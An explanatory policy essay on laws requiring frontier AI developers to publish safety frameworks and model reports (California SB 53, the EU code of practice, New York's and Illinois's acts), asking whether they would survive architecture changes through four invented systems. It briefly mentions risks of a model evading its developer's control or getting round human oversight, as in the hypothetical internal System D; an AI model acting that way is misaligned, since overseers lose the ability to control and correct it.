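# Laws that require AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and whether they would outlast today's models

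## Safety frameworks, model reports and the laws that require them

Since 2025 the European Union and several American states have had rules that require the companies building the most advanced AI models to write down how they deal with severe risks and to publish part of what they write. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's rules began to apply some months earlier, and companies can meet them by following a voluntary code of practice. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

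These rules mostly concern planning and documentation. None prescribes a particular safety test or sets the level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. The company chooses its own tests and safeguards, describes them, and must then do what it described. Supporters see that freedom as a strength, because a rule that names no technique should keep working when techniques change. Whether it does will depend a good deal on what each document must contain and who gets to read it.

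### Foundation models and training compute

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Programmers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. They show the model examples, measure how far its output is from the output they want, and have a computer repeatedly adjust the numbers to reduce the difference.

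Until the late 2010s, developers mostly trained a model for one job, such as filtering spam or recognising faces. A developer trains a foundation model on an enormous and varied collection of text, images or other data, and other people then adapt it to tasks the developer may never have considered. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Even a very strong chess program meets none of these conditions. New York and Illinois copied the definition word for word.

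Each adjustment to a model's weights takes arithmetic, and the total number of operations used in training is the model's training compute. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of a leading data-centre chip of 2023, would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. Regulators use training compute as a rough stand-in for how capable a model is likely to be, partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which it defines as "frontier models", and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

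### Three kinds of document

Suppose a company is about to release a model, M. Three kinds of document bear on the release.

The company's safety framework is its standing policy on severe risks. It might commit the company to test, before any release, whether a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. If the help passed a certain level, the company would have to add filters and guard the weights more closely. The framework does not mention M, and it stays in force from one model to the next until the company revises it.

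The model report is about M specifically. In it, the company records that it ran the biological weapons test, how M scored, whether the score passed the level in the framework, and which safeguards it then added. Developers have published similar reports, called "system cards", for some years.

Model documentation lists M's size, training data, licence and training compute, and the types of input it accepts. A software firm that wants to build a medical records tool on M needs these facts but has little use for the weapons test.

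Laws use different names for these documents and divide their contents differently. A safety framework is a "frontier AI framework" in SB 53 and a "Safety and Security Framework" in the EU's code, while developers have their own titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. California's version of the model report, the "transparency report", combines a few facts of the kind found in model documentation with summaries of risk assessments, whereas the EU puts the two in separate documents for different readers.

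### From voluntary promises to statute

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which no government could enforce. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

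California's legislature tried for something stronger that summer with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required safety protocols for the largest models and let the attorney general sue a developer whose lack of care led to mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), written for CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, attributes the veto to his concern that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. The bills that followed were milder. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, compared the most significant of them, in California, New York and Michigan, and found a shift from liability towards transparency. All three would have required major developers to publish safety protocols.

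The EU imposes similar requirements through its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024. One chapter covers "general-purpose AI models", a category close to foundation models. The main duties are in Article 53, which requires documentation from nearly all providers of such models, and Article 55, which also requires the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk" to assess and reduce risk. "Systemic risk" roughly means that a model is among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale. Because the articles are short, independent experts drafted a code of practice to fill in the details. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. The duties applied to new models from 2 August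 2025, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. According to its preamble, the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise concludes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do. The content of the law's central duty, to publish a safety framework, therefore draws heavily on documents that makers of large language models had written about their own products.

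New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third law on the same template, SB 315, in July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states intended their laws as a coordinated set, and the wording supports this, since whole pages are identical.

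An executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national priorities. In an article for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Dunne credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, though it did not stop the three frontier laws. But in June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft bill that would make the three states' rules federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so such a bill could replace California's requirements as well as copy them.

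### What California requires

SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harms such as discrimination and job losses.

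A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. In it, the developer has to describe its approach to ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments
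4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and test safeguards
6. revising the framework, including what prompts a revision and when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes a death
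9. running the internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight

The statute lists the subjects a developer must address but lets the developer decide what to say about them. On the second subject, for instance, a developer has to explain its thresholds, but no official sets them. On the fifth, it has to describe its approach to using third parties but need not hire any. Because the statute requires developers to "comply with" what they publish, breaking a published commitment violates the law. This gives a cautious developer some reason to promise less.

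The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. They can lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all of this in a system card instead of a separate document. Neither list includes the model's architecture, size or training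 compute, although training compute determines whether the law applies.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Companies often use their strongest models internally before, or without, selling access to them, and the public hears nothing of these models until release. The public will not see the summaries either, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's Public Records Act. The exemption also covers reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must send to the Office within 15 days of discovering an incident. From January 2027 the Office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year.

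The law lets a developer redact its public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years.

### What the EU code requires

The code binds only those who sign it. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, nor were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies that don't sign must still satisfy Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act by other adequate means, as xAI must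 on transparency and copyright.

The code has a chapter on each of those two subjects and one on safety and security. The transparency chapter is built around a template, the *Model Documentation Form*. A provider fills in the form for each model before it reaches the EU market and keeps it for at least ten years. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. Most of the form consists of short factual entries. The provider describes the model's architecture in a recommended 20 words and its main design choices in 100, then lists accepted inputs and outputs, licence, intended uses, sources of training data, and the energy used in training.

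Three columns of boxes show who may receive each entry: the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission; the national authorities; or "downstream providers", the firms that build products on top of the model. The AI Office can learn the training compute to two significant figures, national authorities can learn only its order of magnitude, and downstream providers receive nothing about it. The AI Office gets a figure for the number of parameters, and the others get a range.

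Most of this stays in the provider's files. The AI Office can see entries only on request. It must state the legal basis and purpose, and can ask only for items strictly necessary to its work. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. By contrast, the form's instructions tell providers to make the relevant entries available to downstream providers proactively, and the chapter allows 14 days to supply them. The code encourages but does not require providers to publish the documentation. The AI Act itself requires only one document on this side to be public, a summary of the training data, under Article 53(1)(d).

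*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to models with systemic risk and commits signatories to two documents. One of them, the Safety and Security Framework, serves the same purpose as California's framework but has a few more required parts. The company has to define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would call for, and say whether and how governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to go ahead with a model. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which SB 53 does not require. The framework covers a wider range of harms than California's, since "systemic risk" includes threats to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

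The Model Report contains much more than a transparency report. A signatory describes the model's architecture and training at a high level, supplies its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything), and justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It gives all the evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The report must also cover material changes in the risk landscape. The code's examples include novel architectures that greatly improve capability.

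Signatories must give the AI Office access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of giving it final approval, and to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market. National security law is the only ground for redacting the report. The full report can come up to 15 business days late if the Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version without delay. Signatories must also have a more detailed account of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards ready in case the Office requests it.

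Signatories owe the public far less. Measure 10.2 of the chapter requires them to publish summaries of the Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is, by the code's criteria, as safe as or safer than one that has already passed assessment, or a summary of its Framework if all its models meet that test. Samwald and colleagues do not name anyone who decides when publication is "necessary", so the signatory makes the first judgement. Unlike SB 53, then, the EU code does not impose a duty to publish safety frameworks, and in some cases a signatory could follow it in full without putting anything about safety on its website.

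### New York and Illinois

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the ten subjects, transparency report and redaction rule in California's law almost verbatim. But California has developers describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York has them describe "in detail" how they "handle" it, which may leave less room for a framework made of general intentions.

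New York also adds a regulator. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will receive the quarterly summaries on internal use. A developer that prefers another schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give notice. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people but contains nothing about its models. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Its power to make rules is probably more important in the long run, because it can add reporting or publication requirements, including one to send it frameworks, without a new statute.

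The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same pattern, with a similar disclosure statement and 72-hour rule, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security as the main recipient. Developers must make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's account, lists the independent audit requirement among the most notable additions, along with stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting and a bar on local AI regulation. Developers must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report with a summary, and send the redacted copy to the Agency and the attorney general.

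The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and the audit are not due until 1 January 2028. The section on transparency reports has no date of its own, so on a plain reading those reports start in 2027. For that first year, a large developer would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois did not yet require. This is unlikely to be a problem for companies that already publish a framework for California.

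### Publishing and filing

Anyone can read a document that a developer publishes, while a filed document goes to an authority, often with a legal guarantee of secrecy. Outside researchers, journalists and rival companies can compare published frameworks and catch a firm that contradicts itself, but firms will leave out whatever might help an attacker or a competitor. Officials can see much more in a filed report, but nobody outside can tell whether they understood it or acted on it.

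California relies mainly on publication and the EU mainly on filing. The table shows where each document goes and from what date.

| Law | Document | Who receives it | Due from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework | Public | 1 January 2026 |
| | Transparency report | Public | 1 January 2026 |
| | Summaries of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 1 January 2026 |
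| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model documentation | Downstream providers; AI Office on request, and national authorities through it | 2 August 2025 |
| | Summary of training data | Public | 2 August 2025 |
| | Safety and Security Framework | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | 2 August 2025 |
| | Model Report | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | 2 August 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Public | 1 January 2027 |
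| | Transparency report | Public | 1 January 2027 |
| | Summaries of internal-use risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | 1 January 2027 |
| | Disclosure statement | Same office, which publishes a list of filers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency report | Public | 1 January 2027 |
| | Summaries of internal-use risk | Emergency Management Agency, in confidence | 1 January 2027 |
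| | Disclosure statement | Same agency, which publishes a list of filers | 1 January 2027 |
| | Safety framework | Public | 1 January 2028 |
| | Audit report, redacted | Public; also the agency and the attorney general | 1 January 2028 |

When a company publishes its framework on its website to comply with California law, readers in Europe can see it too, including anything Measure 10.2 would have let the company withhold. But the evaluation samples and the detailed case for accepting a model's risks go to the AI Office in Brussels, and no American state has a right to see them.

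## What it would mean for a disclosure rule to survive a change of architecture

California's list of ten subjects that a safety framework must cover does not mention text, chatbots or language. Whether the duty will hold for what developers build next still depends on what sort of change they make and on what counts as holding.

AI engineers usually use "architecture" for the layout of a neural network, such as the transformer, the layout behind nearly all current language models. Regulators need a broader definition. Here, an architecture change is a change in how developers build AI systems, or in how the systems gain their abilities, that is large enough to break assumptions drawn from today's language models. If a developer replaced the transformer with a new layout but still trained the model once on a huge collection of text and sold access through a chat window, regulators would have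 no reason to treat it differently. But if a developer kept the transformer and let the model go on learning from its users after release, a report written on release day would soon no longer describe the model accurately.

Smaller shifts of this kind have already happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Developers began to get much better results from inference scaling, which means using more computing power while a model works on a question, and not only during training. A count of training operations does not capture these gains.

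### A robust floor

A robust floor is a minimum set of duties that still applies and still yields useful information after an architecture change.

The duties still apply if they bind the developers of the new systems at a time when disclosure could make a difference. The disclosed information is useful if a competent reader could learn from it which severe risks the developer searched for, how it searched, what it found and what it did in response. That reader may be any member of the public or, for a filed document, an official.

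Calling a disclosure rule a robust floor means only that governments and the public would not lose sight of severe risks because engineers had changed their methods. The rule need not be the best one for the new systems, and it need not make them safe. A developer could disclose everything honestly and on time and still have a disaster.

To survive a change of architecture, a disclosure rule needs more than wording that still applies and requirements that developers can still meet. A technology-neutral law names no technique, so its wording fits new systems as well as old ones. But suppose a statute requires each developer to describe its tests for dangerous abilities, and a company builds a type of system for which nobody has devised such tests. The company can comply in full by writing that no established tests exist and that its staff used their professional judgement. It is useful for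 readers to learn that the tests are missing, but they learn nothing about how dangerous the system is.

A law can also be easy to amend. New York's new office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend similar flexibility for the thresholds that decide whom a law covers, including ways to update the numbers and to replace the metric altogether. Such powers are worth having, but they fix a rule only after it has stopped working. Officials first have to notice that the technology has changed, work out what the change means and write a new rule, and companies then need time to comply. Officials also learn about new systems largely from what developers tell them, so if disclosures stop when the technology changes, officials lose the information that would have prompted them to amend the rule.

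### Rules about plans, methods and results

The argument that these laws would outlast today's models rests on the kind of rule they contain. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they regulate a firm's actions, its output, or its planning.

Suppose a state wants to reduce the chance that an AI model will help someone build a biological weapon. It could prescribe a method, such as requiring every developer to filter users' questions and block those about dangerous pathogens. It could prescribe a result, such as requiring a model to refuse at least 99.9 per cent of the questions on an official list. Or it could require each developer to work out how its own model might contribute to a biological attack, decide on safeguards, write the plan down and follow it. Only the last is a process rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call "management-based regulation".

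The method rule fails when a new system does not take questions. The result rule is more durable, because a state can want the same outcome from any technology. But officials need to measure that outcome without waiting for an attack, so they rely on a proxy such as refusals, which applies to only one kind of system. The process rule does not depend on questions or refusals, so the developer of a quite different system could still follow it.

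Coglianese and Lazer argue that process rules can be effective where regulated firms differ a good deal and the government finds it hard to monitor the results it cares about. Both conditions seem to fit AI. Catastrophes are rare, and nobody can observe a small change in their probability. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and that regulators should use flexible process rules instead. The article's press release, the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), gives AI's heterogeneity as a reason. But a leash works only while somebody holds it, and Coglianese and Crum say that flexible rules for AI will likewise demand human oversight.

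American meat inspection shows how such a rule works and why a government might adopt one when an industry changes. For most of the twentieth century, federal inspectors looked at and smelled carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff". According to Coglianese and Lazer, faster processing left inspectors short of time, and concern grew about microbes they could not see or smell. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required processors to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each firm draws a flow chart of its production, identifies what could go wrong at each step, and finds the points at which it can remove or reduce a hazard. It then sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it, plans what to do when a reading is outside the limit, and keeps records.

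A safety framework has much the same structure as the food firm's plan, with thresholds for a model's capabilities in place of the firm's limits. Under the meat rules, though, department inspectors can read the whole plan and every record behind it, and can take their own samples. The firm does not need approval in advance, but it breaks the rules if its plan turns out to be inadequate or if it ships contaminated food. The state laws on frontier AI do not prohibit any result comparable to shipping contaminated food, and the public documents are the developer's own account.

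Coglianese and Lazer also classify disclosure by its purpose. If lawmakers want to inform the public, disclosure is a goal in itself. If they want managers to notice a problem and act on it, compulsory disclosure is an elementary form of process rule, because planning starts with gathering information. SB 53 goes further, since a large developer must also write a plan and comply with it. An entry in the EU's Model Documentation Form is closer to plain information. This difference affects how durable the rules are, because a developer can adapt its plan to a new system, while a list of facts to report stays as officials wrote it.

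### The argument in five premises

A person who believes that today's disclosure rules would be a robust floor has to believe five things:

1. The law will reach the developers of the new systems.
2. The duty to disclose will arise when the risk does.
3. The required content does not presuppose language models.
4. Updating duties will keep the content current.
5. Somebody other than the developer can check the disclosures.

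A process rule does not by itself guarantee the first of these. American rules on chemical accidents, another of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, require firms to analyse what could go wrong in their own plants and give them great freedom over how to do it. Yet the duty applies only to firms that hold more than a specified quantity of a chemical on an official list. A plant working with a dangerous new substance that is not on the list has no such duty. AI laws have coverage tests too, and a rigid test can exclude new systems however flexible the duty is.

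A complete disclosure can still come too late. A rule that ties disclosure to a product's release assumes that the danger begins at about that time. If a system becomes dangerous earlier, or gradually, the document may be published after the harm has occurred or describe a stage the system has already passed.

A developer can also meet a disclosure requirement that no longer suits its system. Some required entries might have no sensible answer. Others might be easy to answer but irrelevant, such as a list of topics that a model refuses to discuss when the model does not converse. This failure is harder to spot than a gap in coverage. If the law does not cover a company, a diligent official may notice that there is no document and wonder why, but if the required content no longer fits, the developer keeps publishing documents of the usual length.

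Even well-chosen facts become outdated. A yearly review may be enough for a system that changes slowly but too infrequent for one that changes every day. The law also has to specify which changes require the company to update its disclosure, and the company is usually the first to judge whether such a change has occurred.

A company that publishes a plan under a law requiring it to comply has some reason to be truthful even if nobody checks, because a court could later use a false statement as evidence. But this deters only companies that expect to be found out, and it does not prevent honest mistakes. The developer of an unfamiliar system may sincerely report that it is harmless because it ran the wrong tests.

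The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 per cent. The premises are probably not independent, since lawmakers who think carefully about coverage are likely to think carefully about timing too. This would raise the figure, but the conclusion could still be doubtful.

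The premises may hold for some duties and fail for others. For instance, a law's transparency reporting requirement might not cover a new system, while the system's developer would still have to report accidents. Some of the law's minimum requirements may therefore survive a change of architecture.

### Disclosure as a way of producing evidence

The California Report makes the best-known case for building such a floor now, before anyone knows what AI will look like in ten years. Newsom commissioned it from Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford in September 2024, the month of his veto. It appeared on 17 June 2025, about three months before he signed SB 53, and endorses no particular bill.

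The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in an international review of AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may already have happened, particularly if AI abilities improve in sudden leaps. The report recommends policies that themselves produce evidence: public disclosure by developers, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

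The argument for disclosure rules is that developers know more than anyone else about their own models but share little of what they know. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47 per cent for information about risks, 31 per cent for the measures taken against them and 15 per cent for the effects of models in use. Much of the missing information already exists inside the companies, so publishing it costs them comparatively little. Once it is public, officials can judge whether existing practice is good enough or they need stronger rules, and can aim their limited enforcement at the right companies.

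A disclosure rule is useful under very different futures. If developers keep testing for biological risks and find little, the government has grounds for leaving them alone, and if they find a lot, it has grounds for acting and some idea of what to act on. A law that required a particular safeguard instead would depend on one forecast being right.

Bommasani and colleagues support their argument with examples from industries in which firms knew about a danger and kept quiet. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and described a 25 per cent rise in its concentration by 2000 as realistic, but oil companies later called such projections speculative. An early duty to disclose might have made these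 findings public decades sooner.

These cases are imperfect comparisons for an architecture change, because tobacco and oil companies had the evidence. A company that has just built a new type of AI system may not understand its dangers at all, and no rule can make it disclose what nobody knows. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report argues most fully for disclosure, partly accept this. They write that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology, and they want many independent evaluators to examine it. They call transparency necessary but insufficient, and under the motto "trust but verify" they treat the possibility of checking as a condition of its success. In response to the charge of "transparency washing", in which the pursuit of disclosure replaces real improvement, they argue that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and governments press for accountability,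 provided that there are clear standards and a plan for using what is disclosed.

It also argues that training compute should not be the only test of which companies are covered, and that it works best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look.

The early internet linked a small community of people who trusted each other, and its designers chose protocols that relied on that trust. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses persisted for decades because so much already depended on the original design. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this history that governments should act early, before designs are settled. But a legal threshold or reporting template from 2025 is also an early design choice. Companies build compliance departments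 around it, other states copy its wording, and it may become as hard to change as an internet protocol.

The evidence argument also depends on the premises it is supposed to support. Disclosure produces evidence only about the systems the law reaches and the risks the documents cover. If both are defined around today's language models, officials will gather excellent evidence about those models but very little about whatever replaces them, for which the evidence dilemma would be worst.

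### What process rules have achieved in other industries

In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturing plants that handled toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. The states did not specify how plants should reduce risk or by how much. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare changes at plants under these laws with changes at plants elsewhere. Plants that had to plan made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing production to create less waste.

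The comparison group makes this stronger than most evidence on process rules. Since the late 1980s, a federal law had required manufacturers across the country to report their toxic releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants in both groups were already disclosing, so the difference between them reflects the duty to plan. Bennear's result supports the planning requirement in laws like SB 53, which also require publication. However, the plants report the register's figures themselves.

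*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in the timing and design of states' pollution prevention programmes, and also found strong evidence that these programmes could affect toxic pollution. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, agreed that such strategies can bring improvements but judged the gains too small or too unreliable for them to be the mainstay of environmental protection. That view is compatible with using process rules as a minimum requirement, but it counts against expecting them to replace stronger rules.

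Britain's offshore oil industry offers a closer parallel, because its older safety rules had outlived the technology they were written for. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, trace them to licence clauses based on a 1930s regime for drilling on land. The detailed, prescriptive rules that followed encouraged what the paper calls a "compliance mentality". Companies met the listed requirements and had little reason to study each platform's particular dangers. On 6 July 1988 a gas leak on the Piper Alpha platform led to explosions that killed 167 of the 229 people on board.

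After a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, the government replaced this approach in 1992 with a requirement for a "safety case", a document in which the operator of an installation must show that it has identified the major hazards and reduced the risk to people to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. The operator chooses how to do this. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assesses every safety case, and from the end of November 1995 it was unlawful to operate an installation without an accepted one.

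HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) looked at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures to compare risk before and after the operators' planned improvements. The expected number of deaths across all 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a cut of about 70 per cent. This estimate comes from the operators' risk calculations and assumes that they would complete the planned work. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction, and the other ten combined for only about half a death a year. HSE said that it could not separate the effect of the regulations from that of other laws, commercial pressures and changes that companies made after the disaster. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced their systems for managing safety, and most of the rest credited the Cullen inquiry.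 The industry spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying by the end of 1995.

Later figures on oil and gas leaks, the usual first step towards an explosion, can be used to check the regime against real events. Acheampong and colleagues found that leaks fell by about 3.2 per cent a year between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the number, age, type and location of installations. The yearly average of major leaks dropped from 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12. But all British installations came under the new regime, so there is no comparison group, and the regression starts after the regulations took effect. When the researchers added the oil price to their model, since low prices can lead companies to cut spending on safety, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Leaks certainly fell, and the safety case is a plausible part of the reason, but the data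 don't show how large a part. As the 30th anniversary of Piper Alpha approached, Duckett's *Offshore industry has come "perilously close to disaster", warns HSE* reported the regulator's warning that too many leaks were still occurring.

How the regulator behaved may matter more for AI law than the size of the effect. By March 1995 HSE had sent operators 13 notices of problems they had to resolve before it would accept a safety case, and 575 more about problems that might prevent acceptance. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, HSE accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none, but it accepted many only after operators had committed to major improvements. HSE thought the indirect effect might be at least as large, because operators prepared more thoroughly when they knew an expert would probe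 their work. SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws and the EU code do not require a company to wait for an official to accept its safety documents. The offshore record therefore supports a stronger rule than any of these, and an AI law that required only the document could not count on the same results.

The offshore regime also had trouble with installations unlike the one that inspired it. Managers of drilling companies told HSE's researchers that the regulations were a response to an explosion on a large production platform, and doubted that the rules were relevant to mobile drilling rigs. One respondent complained about having to produce separate safety cases for installations of identical design. HSE's assessors found it unclear what "suitable and sufficient" risk calculation meant for drilling rigs in particular. The general duty applied to everyone, but people disagreed about whether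 the documents it produced were much use for these rigs. AI disclosures could have a similar but worse problem after a change of architecture.

### Four invented systems

The five premises are easier to test against particular systems than against the future in general. The four systems in the table, including their names and numbers, are invented to test the rules. Each hypothetical developer earns more than $500 million a year and does business in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, so neither revenue nor location takes it outside the law.

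| Invented system | What it is | Training compute | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Language model that updates itself every night | 2×10^26 operations, then 10^23 more each night | Public |
| System B | General computer-using agent, trained by a new method, that produces no text or images | 10^24 operations | Public |
| System C | Five models that work together | 4×10^25 operations each, 2×10^26 in total | Public |
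| System D | Powerful language model | More than 10^26 operations | Only its developer's staff |

System A begins as an ordinary, very large language model, but it learns continually, adjusting its weights every night based on that day's use. Each update takes one two-thousandth of the compute of the original training, so no single update looks like the creation of a new model. But the updates add up to 3.65×10^25 operations after a year, about 18 per cent of the original training, and to 10^26 after 1,000 nights. Over that time, the model may gain an ability it lacked at release, and there may be no particular night when anyone could say this happened. Bommasani and colleagues mention in passing that thresholds will have to deal with more continual ways of developing models, but they do not say how.

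System B is a hypothetical software agent, meaning a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions without a person directing each one. A user sets the goal, and System B moves the pointer, presses keys and launches programs to achieve it. These control signals are its only output, so it does not answer questions or explain itself, and it leaves no written reasoning to inspect. It is as good at computer work, including breaking into other computers, as the best language models, but its developer trained it with a hundredth of the compute at which SB 53 begins to apply. The compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen before. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model as an example, though that drop was less abrupt.

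System C makes it hard to decide what counts as one model. Its developer trains five models separately and sells them as one service. One plans, one writes code, one searches the scientific literature, one runs simulations, and one checks the others' work. Suppose the five together could give someone much help with a biological weapon, but none could alone. Testing each model separately would find nothing alarming. The five models' total training compute equals that of System A before its first update, but each has used only 40 per cent of California's threshold.

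System D has the most conventional design of the four, but its developer has decided not to sell it. Employees use it to write software, run experiments and help design its successor, and it has wide access to the company's own computers. This contradicts the assumption that a developer's most powerful model will soon be a product. A model that no customer has used can still cause harm from inside a company if it evades its operators' control or a thief copies its weights. Bommasani and colleagues point out that biosecurity rules already govern internal research, whether or not anything is released to the public.

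## Which models and developers are covered

The first premise is that disclosure laws will cover the developers of new kinds of AI. In both California and the EU, coverage depends largely on training compute, and developers can make a system more capable in several ways without adding much to the amount counted.

### California's test

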